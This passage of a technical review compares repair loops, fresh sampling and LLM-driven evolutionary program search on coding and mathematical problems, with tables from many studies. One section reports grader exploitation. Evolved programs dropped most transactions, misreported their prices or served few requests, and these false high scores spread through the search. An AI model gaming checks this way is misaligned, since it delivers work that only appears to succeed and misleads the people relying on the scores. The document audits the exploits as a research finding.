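| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 66,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 78,000 |

Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh samples, and it matched or beat them for every model but the smallest. Arimbur concludes that feedback becomes more valuable as models improve, and that repair saves tokens because the model writes only a corrected function.

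The saving probably arose because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the baseline apparently drew all five samples even when the first was correct. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair therefore took 236 attempts and fresh sampling took 820. Repair used more tokens per attempt, about 475 compared with 282, because its later prompts contained code and error messages.

The last column of the table estimates how many tokens fresh sampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first success. The estimate assumes that the first fresh sample passes as often as the first attempt in the repair run. By this estimate, repair used 1.4 to 1.9 times as many tokens as fresh sampling. The totals count tokens read and written equally, and giving less weight to tokens read would narrow the gap.

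The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Repair used a temperature of 0 and fresh sampling used 0.8, so the two methods differed in more than the feedback. Repair led by six problems on Scout and four on Llama 70B. When Arimbur ran the same repair prompt on Llama 70B again, the model solved 87.8% of problems after two repairs, compared with 90.9% in the main run. That 3.1-point difference is larger than repair's 2.4-point lead. Repair may be about as good as fresh sampling for the three larger models, but this comparison doesn't establish that it is better or cheaper.

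Asking the models to reason about the error before fixing it improved the results further, as it had for Zheng and colleagues. With only two repairs, Llama 70B reached 96.3% and Qwen3 reached 97.0%. The models were not asked to reason in the same way when producing fresh samples, so part of the gain may come from reasoning rather than repair.

### A placebo for execution feedback

A test of repair prompts needs a control similar to a placebo. Adding test results to a prompt also makes it longer and changes its format, and either change could affect the output regardless of what the results contain.

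*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports such a trial, run in June 2026 with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It used 290 pairs of a model and a problem that the model had failed to solve in eight earlier samples. The pairs covered 202 different problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model made four new attempts at each of its problems with each type of prompt. A problem counted as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests and a set of tests that never appeared in a prompt. The "facts" in the table are up to six failed public tests, each with its input and expected output.

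| What the prompt added to the task | Problems solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Execution facts, without the failed program | 15 |
| The failed program and the instruction | 8 |
| The failed program, the instruction and placebo text | 11 |
| The failed program, the instruction and execution facts | 26 |

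Fresh sampling solved 25 problems that showing the model the failed program alone did not, and missed seven that it did, for a net gain of 18. This happened even though İşcan had selected the problems on which fresh sampling had just failed eight times. The instruction can't explain most of the gap, since including it without code reduced the number solved by only three. The harm came from the failed program or the longer prompt. Giving the models the execution facts without the program also did worse than an empty prompt, so adding information other than failed code could hurt these small models too.

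The placebo prompt had the same program, instruction, layout and number of bullet points as the prompt with the facts, but its bullets were general statements about requirements, with no function names or test values. The model solved 11 problems with the placebo and 26 with the facts, which suggests that the content of the facts helped, not just the presence of a list. On a further 60 problems, the model solved two more with the placebo than with the facts, but that sample was too small to be conclusive.

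The facts brought repair back to the level of fresh sampling, with each method solving 26 problems. Only six of those were solved by both. The tie does not show that the methods are equivalent, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points and each method's success rate is just 9%. Repair's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about half to about one and a half times that of fresh sampling. To show equivalence, an experimenter would choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as two points in either direction, and show that the whole interval lies within it. With results this variable, a two-point margin would take at least 1,400 problems.

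The order of the successes also shows how much luck was involved. Repair solved 17 of its 26 problems in the first two attempts. Fresh sampling solved 4, 4, 7 and 11 new problems over its four attempts, so it had only eight after two but caught up by the end. With independent draws, the expected number of new solutions can only fall as the easier problems drop out, so the rise was due to chance. If the experiment had stopped after two attempts, it would have shown a large lead for repair.

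The budgets were equal only in the number of programs written. Prompts with code and facts were 3.6 times as long as the prompts for fresh samples, so equal compute would have allowed some extra fresh samples.

İşcan then looked at how close the best earlier program had come to passing. On the 159 problems where it had failed every public test, fresh sampling solved eight more problems than code plus facts. Where it had passed at least a third of the tests, code plus facts solved ten more. This pattern suggests repairing programs that nearly work and discarding the rest, but İşcan found it only after seeing the results. In new attempts at 69 of the nearly working programs, repair solved six more problems than fresh sampling but only one more than the placebo. If anything helped, it was probably the nearly correct code and not the facts.

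### Whether stronger models make repair worthwhile

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, July 2026) extended the placebo test to larger models. Each model wrote one program for each of the 378 exercises in MBPP+ and retried up to eight times if the program failed. All retries used the same temperature and stopped at the first success, which avoids the two main problems in Arimbur's comparison. The placebo here was the failed program with a notice that it was wrong.

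| Prompt for the retries | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only (fresh sampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Fresh sampling scored higher than repair with the 1.5B model, while at 7B the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The diagnosis prompt had a slight lead at 7B but used 2.5 times as many generated tokens. The choice of baseline reverses the conclusion for the 1.5B model, where repair with test output scored 12.2 points above a single attempt but 6.1 points below fresh retries.

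Verma found no measurable benefit from the test output over the placebo at any size, which conflicts with İşcan's main result. This was even though Verma's feedback came from the same tests that decided the score, which should have favoured repair. The choice of problems may explain the difference, since İşcan kept only those that eight samples had failed to solve.

When the prompt contained a failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Verma calls this anchoring. Anchoring was about as strong in the 7B model as in the smaller ones but hurt the 7B model less, perhaps because its failed programs were closer to correct.

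Verma also tested DeepSeek-Coder models and a less compressed version of the 1.5B model. Across six configurations, the harm from showing the failed program fell as the success rate of the first attempt rose, with a correlation of 0.96. This is partly because a model that solves 71% of exercises on the first attempt can lose at most the other 29%, while a model that solves 20% can lose up to 80%. As a share of the exercises that needed a retry, the losses are 17%, 18%, 14%, 17%, 11% and 7%, ordered from the weakest configuration to the strongest. By this measure, the correlation is only about 0.6, and the decline appears only in the two largest models.

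Model strength still explains part of the disagreement. Fresh sampling clearly beats repair below about 3 billion parameters, the two methods are close at 7 or 8 billion, and repair looks competitive in Arimbur's larger models. But GPT-4o did worse in a plain repair loop than with fresh samples, and Li and Li found that, for a 27-billion-parameter model on hard Lean proofs, error messages gave no benefit over fresh attempts. Task difficulty and whether the model reasons before retrying also matter. None of these studies applied the placebo test to a frontier model, so the trend in small models is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

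### Frontier agents on whole repositories

On larger software tasks, a coding agent reads files, runs tests and edits its work many times before submitting it, so a single fresh attempt already includes a repair loop. The choice is between continuing from earlier work and starting again from the original files.

Starting from failed code can greatly reduce even frontier agents' success rates. In *SWE-Residual* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues gave five frontier agents code that another agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The agents saw the original request and the modified files, but they got no test output and weren't told that anything was wrong. On tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-6-Sol's success rate fell from 65.6% with a clean start to 33.5% with the failed code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. The smallest drop among the five agents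 was 20.6 percentage points.

The inherited work passed 98.4% of the hidden tests in the median case. Yet in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests when they started without the inherited changes. No agent discarded those changes. GPT-6-Sol was the most critical of them, identifying the fault and trying to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, compared with at most two of 30 for each of three other agents.

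These agents were in a worse position than a model in a repair loop because they weren't told that the code had failed. Other models had also written the code. The experiment therefore shows how much unlabelled failed work can harm a frontier agent, but not whether the agent could have repaired that work if it had seen the output of the failing tests.

Continuing a run can also work better than restarting it. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyses 147,002 records of coding agents and simulates rules for abandoning a run early. In 111 of 112 configurations with limits of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens, continuing solved more tasks than restarting and used fewer tokens on average. Unlike the work in *SWE-Residual*, these runs had not yet failed. Early behaviour also barely predicted which attempts at a given task would fail, so the stopping rules cut off some attempts that would have succeeded.

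An agent can also reuse part of an earlier run. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified this was up to 17.4% cheaper than starting every attempt from scratch and solved up to 3.8% more tasks. On the same benchmark, *SWE-Lego* (2026) finds that extra steps within a run help most when the step limit is low, and that after this gain levels off, further improvement comes mainly from parallel runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten leading models, also finds that longer runs reach a plateau. In that study, parallel runs were limited because the models often failed to choose the correct answer from the ones they had produced. HumanEval experiments use tests to choose the answer, but a developer who requests a new feature may not have a complete set of tests for it.

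*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measures when it stops being worthwhile for an agent to continue. It uses 14 problems with scored submissions, such as making GPU code faster. Independent sampling provides an exact reference for progress on such problems. Among n + m independent samples, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to express the odds of winning, taking ten times as many samples always adds 400 points.

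The four agent systems in the study, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several initially gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but across all problems combined, every system had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues used the point where gains fell below that rate to decide how long a session should be. On a shape-packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. The best result from three sessions should therefore beat the long session's result about 82% of the time and the best of the ten short sessions about 89% of the time.

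## Program search and mathematical discovery against independent sampling

Many problems in mathematics and engineering grade solutions by a score rather than as pass or fail. In one circle-packing problem, for example, a program must place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Finding a good packing is hard, but a short script can check any packing and add up its radii. The usual way to apply a language model to such problems is evolutionary search, which became well known in 2025 through Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve.

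AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). At each step, ordinary code picks one of them, the parent, and prompts the model to improve it. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, which then joins a database. According to *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), the database ranks its programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some when it is full. The better programs therefore tend to stay in the database and become parents.

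This loop learns from reward, but much of that learning comes from the code around the model, which uses the scores to choose which attempts the model sees. Scores can therefore rise even if the prompt doesn't include them, as long as some of the model's edits improve the program it was given.

The simplest version always edits the incumbent, the best program so far. This is hill climbing, the method that solved the ten-bit puzzle, with a language model proposing the changes. Larger open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve keep an archive of programs. They sometimes choose a weaker program as the parent to avoid getting stuck, and add others from the archive to the prompt as inspiration.

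Developers of these systems have reported that the added search components help. On circle packing, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) found in *ShinkaEvolve* that choosing parents by score and number of offspring beat both repeated edits to the initial program and hill climbing, which started fast but soon levelled off. On a version with 32 circles, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) reported in *CodeEvolve* that only their full method beat AlphaEvolve's result, while repeatedly using the initial prompt and solution did not. Such comparisons usually give every method the same number of programs, regardless of how many tokens each program takes.

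### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, matched the methods by cost instead. They spent $20 per method on each of nine problems for which AlphaEvolve's developers had reported results. The methods included ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The remaining method, sequential conditioned sampling, drew programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt also contained three programs from the previous batch and the bounds they had reached. The code picked these at random from the programs that had run successfully, so any preference for the better ones had to come from the model. This makes the method closer to in-context learning from reward than evolutionary search is.

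Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and lost on five, while the sequential method won four and lost three. All three methods found the same bound on the other two problems. The sequential method did better than independent sampling on four problems and worse on two. Seeing earlier attempts and their scores may therefore have been worth the longer prompts, but nine problems are too few to establish this.

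Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change several of these results. Some of the simple methods' wins over ShinkaEvolve also mean little. In the eleven-dimensional kissing-number problem, the goal is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that they all touch it. Both simple methods fit 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve fit 402, but AlphaEvolve had already fit 593.

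All methods got the same plain description of each problem, because hints can distort a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in three runs out of three, compared with one out of three with the plain description. (If the advice made no difference, a split this favourable to it would still occur one time in five.)

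The same advice made the simple methods worse, lowering the sum of radii from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the sequential method. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the advice to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Independent sampling did improve when given an exact function for computing the radii, and it then matched ShinkaEvolve's best result with 1,000 samples.

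Changing the formulation of a problem could matter more than changing the method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then let the programs search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

### What a proposal costs

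Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, went back to the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini to measure how many extra tokens evolutionary search uses because of its longer prompts. The runs covered five tasks and three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination of task and method. For comparison, they independently sampled 8,000 programs per task from prompts containing only the task description.

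Two of the tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, were mathematical. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning cheap ways to send data to several places (Cloudcast), and scheduling transactions.

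A proposal (one new program from evolutionary search) used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens, mainly because its prompt contains the parent and other programs from the archive, and both grow during a run. Retries and extra calls to steer the search add to the total.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in independent samples | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples |
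|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 1.4% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 3.6% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 0.0% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 0.4% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

With the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method and fell slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all Heilbronn tasks. These figures exclude programs that exploited faults in the graders.

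Counting tokens instead of proposals gives independent sampling almost six times as many attempts, but lowers evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Oved and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how the budget is counted. The extra attempts make so little difference because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. On Heilbronn, the last doubling of the samples raised the best score by 1.4%. Even if every further doubling did the same, independent sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times the budget, to close evolution's 23% lead.

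A small percentage lead can also be important. In circle packing, evolution's 4% lead means that it approached a sum of radii of 2.636, while independent sampling stopped at about 2.53. AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on this problem, from 2.634 to 2.63586, was less than 0.1%. Whether a 4% lead matters therefore depends on whether the user wants a decent packing or a record.

The comparison also stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the independent samples run out, and so covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, so, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge, the cutoff favours sampling and evolution's leads are lower bounds.

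Giving tokens read the same weight as tokens written also favours sampling. Suppose a proposal uses 28,000 tokens, of which the model writes 6,000, and a sample uses 5,000, of which it writes 4,000. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the proposal costs about 2.5 times as much as the sample, not 5.6 times. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, a program from ShinkaEvolve cost slightly less than an independently sampled one, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve used cheaper models for some of the work.

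The small leads don't carry over reliably to other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, much as before. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, it led by 6% to 59%. On Cloudcast, its lead was at most 5% with GPT-5 mini and at least 53% with Gemini. Across all three models, evolution led by 5% or less in only 13 of 30 combinations.

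### Programs that exploit the grader

The largest lead in Oved and colleagues' logs came from a faulty grader. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored five times as high as the best independent sample. The task had three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the program scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297. The grader checked the order of the scheduled transactions but not whether any were missing. When Oved and colleagues required all 300, AdaEvolve's lead fell from 406% to 2%.

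Evolutionary search spreads such exploits because a program that gets a false high score becomes a parent. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced. Best-of-n sampling would also return an exploit if it drew one, but the exploit would not affect later draws.

These faults are easy to miss in a small study. Only three of the 120 runs on transaction scheduling ended with a program that dropped most of its work, but keeping the best of 40 runs will select such a program. Cloudcast's grader calculated costs from data that the program submitted, so a program could misreport its prices. On PRISM, the top program in 22 of 120 runs served only 2% of requests, and a check on the success rate excluded these programs. The graders for circle packing and Heilbronn checked the submitted solution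 in full, and the audit found no exploits on either task.

Users of AlphaEvolve have had the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system, describes programs that the evaluator scored highly because they returned an unexpected type of value.

### More runs or longer runs

A search limited to 800 proposals can be split into four runs of 200 steps or 40 runs of 20. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026), which came a month before their token study, uses 40 runs per combination to calculate the expected best score for every such split. On PRISM with about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

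The number of runs can also change which method appears better. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score with a single run, but EvoX had the highest with 40. On Cloudcast, EvoX rose from last place with one run to first with 40, although the later audit found a program with false prices among EvoX's best on that task. AdaEvolve's best split on transaction scheduling used runs of only 40 steps, but this probably reflects how soon the exploit appeared, not how long a useful run should be.

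A user can avoid fixing the split in advance by starting several runs and dropping the weakest. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested this on three mathematical problems with four models. They started 12 runs with various search designs and cut them to five, then two, then one as the runs progressed. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% when they spent the same budget on five full runs that always edited the best program so far.

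Dropping runs works because the runs that score best early tend to stay ahead. Halfway scores correlated with final scores at above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 model-problem pairs. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a run's final best score can't be lower than its halfway best.

The same experiment also tests the extra components of evolutionary systems. With the same number of programs, none of the 30 designs was reliably better than editing the best program, and the complete OpenEvolve design had the lowest overall ranking. Gupta and colleagues did not include independent sampling, so their results show which kind of editing works but not whether editing is better than sampling independently.

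### Editing only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compares the simplest kind of editing with repeated sampling. In each round of Hill Sampling, a frozen model makes 64 or 512 independent edits to the current program, and the best edited version replaces that program if it scores at least as high. Repeated sampling makes the same number of edits, but always to the original program.

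The two methods therefore differ only in which program they show the model. The editing prompt contains the incumbent's code but not its score, so any advantage of Hill Sampling comes from selection, not from the model's response to a reward.

Beck and colleagues matched compute by the number of completions. This is fairer here than in most comparisons because both prompts contain a single program, so their token counts should be close unless the incumbent grows much longer than the original.

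The experiments covered three problems, with a different model for each and three runs per method. On circle packing, only variants of Hill Sampling reached the top score. Hill Sampling's best packing, which took 14 rounds of 512 edits, has a sum of radii of 2.6359831, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.6358628.

The goal in Erdős' minimum-overlap problem is to find a function whose largest overlap with shifted copies of its complement is as small as possible. Hill Sampling again had the best single result, although repeated sampling did well on average. In a longer run, Hill Sampling reached 0.380898, slightly below AlphaEvolve's 0.380923, but a system that also trains the model during the search had already reached 0.380876.

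The last problem asks for a set of whole numbers with many more distinct differences than sums. The methods did not differ significantly, and each reached the same top score in at least one run. This was probably because the starting program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain much larger numbers. Beck and colleagues later used another model, removed the starting program and mentioned in the prompt that the best known set was sparse. The best score then rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

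On the Erdős problem, they also tried adding information to the prompt. One version showed the model a history of programs, responses and rewards, which makes it in-context learning from reward. Another added the output from running the program. Both did worse than Hill Sampling, as did several ways of choosing more than one parent.

The version with rewards comes close to directly testing whether a model should see its history or only its best program, and showing only the best program worked better. But the history had little chance to help, because Beck and colleagues maintained 512 histories in parallel and reset each after four steps. With the same number of completions as in the main comparison, each history would have received only about ten attempts.

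Hill Sampling was also compared with evolution strategies, which change the model's weights. This method adds random noise to the weights to make 64 variants of the model, scores a program from each, and moves the weights in the directions that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Sampling from the random variants without updating the weights gave better best scores, and repeated sampling from the unmodified model gave the highest of the three.

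### Equal tokens on programming contests

The largest comparison with a token budget uses problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site where programs compete for the highest score. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 40 problems. The methods could use results from five public test cases during the search, and hidden cases determined the final score.

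| Method | Programs tested per problem | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (adapted version) | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE, a tree search | 47 | 1,429 |
| Short chains, each from the problem statement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains, mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Short chains of revisions did best. In the version that always starts from the problem statement, the model writes a program, revises it five times using test results, and then starts over. This is best-of-n sampling in which each sample is a short repair loop. It scored 133 points more than ordinary best-of-n sampling, although it tested only about half as many programs.

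Starting from the best program so far did not clearly improve results further. The single long chain scored lower than the short ones, but Xu and colleagues could not distinguish between them with 50 public test cases.

ShinkaEvolve scored about the same as best-of-n sampling. Programs from its archive filled almost half of each prompt, so its token budget allowed only 27 new programs. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points less than FlashEvolve, so the small number of programs doesn't fully explain its score. Using Gemini models on ten of these problems, Gideoni and colleagues had similarly found that independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight when both methods generated 50 programs.

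Equal token budgets again favoured independent sampling in dollar terms. On a ten-problem subset, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 with best-of-n sampling and $4.40 with FlashEvolve, because more of the tokens in independent sampling are output, which is priced higher. If Xu and colleagues had matched the methods by dollars, chains of revisions would have had a larger token budget than independent sampling.

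The size of the advantage is less certain. FlashEvolve led best-of-n sampling by 260 points on the ten problems that Xu and colleagues used to develop it, but by only 67 points on the other 30, and that smaller lead could be due to chance. On ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, best-of-n sampling scored 75.2% of the best result found, short chains from the problem statement scored 73.2%, and FlashEvolve scored 77.2%. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

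Xu and colleagues also reduced the feedback to the total score and the number of valid test cases. The short chains from the problem statement turned 52% of partly failing programs into fully valid ones at the next revision with full feedback, and 36% with the reduced feedback. But the final score fell by at most 42 points, within the margin of error. Error messages make individual repairs more likely, but much of the advantage over best-of-n sampling may not depend on them.

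### Tasks that favour editing and tasks that favour fresh draws

Editing helps most when a good program can be improved many times and a new independent sample rarely does as well. Oved and colleagues give this explanation for the Heilbronn problem, and Gideoni and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Using a different model and a budget set in dollars, Gideoni and colleagues reached 0.0334 with independent sampling and 0.0365 with the sequential method on their version of the problem.

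The advantage is smaller when one program can do much of the searching itself. Beck and colleagues' best program for circle packing tries 128 starting layouts and improves each with a standard numerical optimiser. An independent sample that contains a good optimiser can therefore run thousands of hill-climbing steps without using more tokens. This may be why independent sampling performs almost as well as elaborate systems on several of the mathematical problems.

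Independent sampling does worst when almost none of the samples work. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two functions for a simulated agent, one that determined what the agent could observe and one that determined how much reward it received. They scored each pair of functions by training an agent with it and measuring how often the agent succeeded. They compared 30 independent samples with 30 steps of evolution on two grid-world tasks and two robotics tasks.

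On the medium grid task, the independent samples had an average success rate of 2.1%, while evolution found a design that reached 97%. On the hard grid task, the figures were 0.8% and 76%. The best independent sample was far below the evolved design on all four tasks. For the grid tasks, this follows from the averages, because 30 samples averaging 2.1% can't include one above 63%, and 30 averaging 0.8% can't include one above 24%.

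Evolution and independent sampling had the same number of designs and the same training for each, but evolution used more tokens because its prompts contained the parent, the best designs so far and recent errors. Each run took one to seven hours of GPU time for training and $3 to $11 for the language model. Equal spending would therefore have allowed some extra independent samples, but probably not several times as many.

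More seriously, the published comparison on the hard task uses the best of five evolutionary runs. Another run reached 69%, but the other three stalled below 10%, so a typical run may have done no better than the best independent sample. The advantage on the medium task is much more convincing because all five runs reached at least 87%.

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) found a weaker advantage for evolution in designing controllers that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services. They ran each method ten times, with 64 proposals per run, and scored the results on new data. On their scale, 0% was a simple baseline and 100% was a reference controller that knew the true state of the network. Independent prompting reached 16.3% and evolution from scratch reached 32.1%. The runs varied so much that this gap is only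 just distinguishable from chance, and evolution used longer prompts.

The starting program made more difference than the choice between these two methods. A simple rule written by hand reached 58.9%, far ahead of evolution from scratch, and evolution that started from this rule reached 64.9%. But a starting program with a lower score sometimes led to a better result. On the data used for the search, a 40-line program improved from 0.204 to 0.564, while a 134-line program rose only from 0.297 to 0.394.

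Editing can fail when it starts from a bad program. On one AtCoder problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In all nine, it kept returning to a best program that had passed no public test cases. When Xu and colleagues made it start from scratch until a program passed at least one case, two of three runs produced a valid program.

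## Models trained to use earlier attempts, and agents on long tasks

Ordinary training rewards a language model for a single good answer, so any skill it has at using earlier scores is a by-product. Researchers can also train a model specifically to improve across attempts. Its weights still do not change while it works on a task, but the training takes compute that a comparison on individual tasks does not count.

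### Imitating a learner or predicting the best action

Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on records of another program learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its clumsy first episodes to its competent last ones. (An episode is one complete run at a task, such as one game.) They then trained the transformer to predict the algorithm's next action by minimising

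−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾),

where n numbers the tasks, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is what the algorithm observed before acting, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to then.

The transformer is trained with the same kind of loss that teaches a language model to predict the next word, but its data are records of an algorithm getting better over time. To predict the algorithm's later actions accurately, the transformer has to predict better play than it sees in the history. The history therefore has to span several episodes, since one episode contains little or no improvement. A version trained only on expert play did poorly on a bandit task.

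In one test task, Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find a hidden goal on a 9 × 9 grid. It knows its own position but learns where the goal is only from the reward for reaching it. Independent attempts must search for the goal again each time, while an agent that remembers earlier episodes can return to it. Laskin and colleagues report that, across their tasks, the transformer learned with fixed weights and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

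The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), doesn't need records of learning. It sees past actions and rewards, which can come from random play, and predicts the best action for the task. For bandit problems, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, write its objective as minimising the average of

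−Σₜ log π(a* | Dₜ),

where Dₜ contains the first t actions and their rewards, and a* is the best action. The trainer therefore has to know the best action for every training task, although the 2023 paper found that actions from another trained agent worked almost as well.

Nothing in this objective mentions exploration, but the model explores because it draws its actions at random from its own prediction. Suppose the evidence so far gives button A a 70% chance of being the best and button B a 30% chance. The loss is lowest if the model predicts exactly those probabilities, so an ideal model presses B three times in ten and becomes more decisive as rewards come in. (Chen and colleagues found that trained networks depart from this ideal.)

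This kind of training can make learning very fast. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on 5 × 5 grids with a hidden reward and tested it on grids with unfamiliar observations. The transformer's context was a record of another program's exploration. Once that record contained a single reward, the transformer collected nearly the maximum return. In more than 60% of tests it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2% for random behaviour. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, did clearly worse with the same record, but it had no earlier training, while the transformer had been trained on many similar grids.

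### Rewarding success over several episodes

These small networks can only act in the kind of world they were trained on. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to a language model, Qwen3-4B. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three episodes at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection and starts again from the beginning, with the earlier episode and the reflection in its prompt. Training maximises the average of

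R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃,

where Rₙ is the reward from episode n and γ is usually 0.6. (Rewards within an episode are also discounted.) A move in a failed first episode gets credit if it leads to a success in the second, so the model has a reason to use early episodes to gather information. The episodes stop at the first success. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, the objective would therefore equal the coverage of three attempts. A lower γ puts more weight on succeeding early.

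Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the original model and with models trained on single episodes. The table includes GiGPO, the strongest of the four single-episode methods. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Success with one attempt → within three | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% → 12.9% | 4.5% → 8.6% | 1.4% → 2.3% |
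| Original model with Reflexion | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| Trained on single episodes (GiGPO) | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
| Trained across episodes (LaMer) | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

The original model gained almost nothing from writing reflections, so LaMer's improvement across attempts came from training and not just from the prompt format. On MineSweeper, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but then solved 40% of the boards it had failed, compared with 6% for GiGPO. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting within episodes, LaMer's results still score higher under the training objective, at 0.60 compared with 0.54 for GiGPO.

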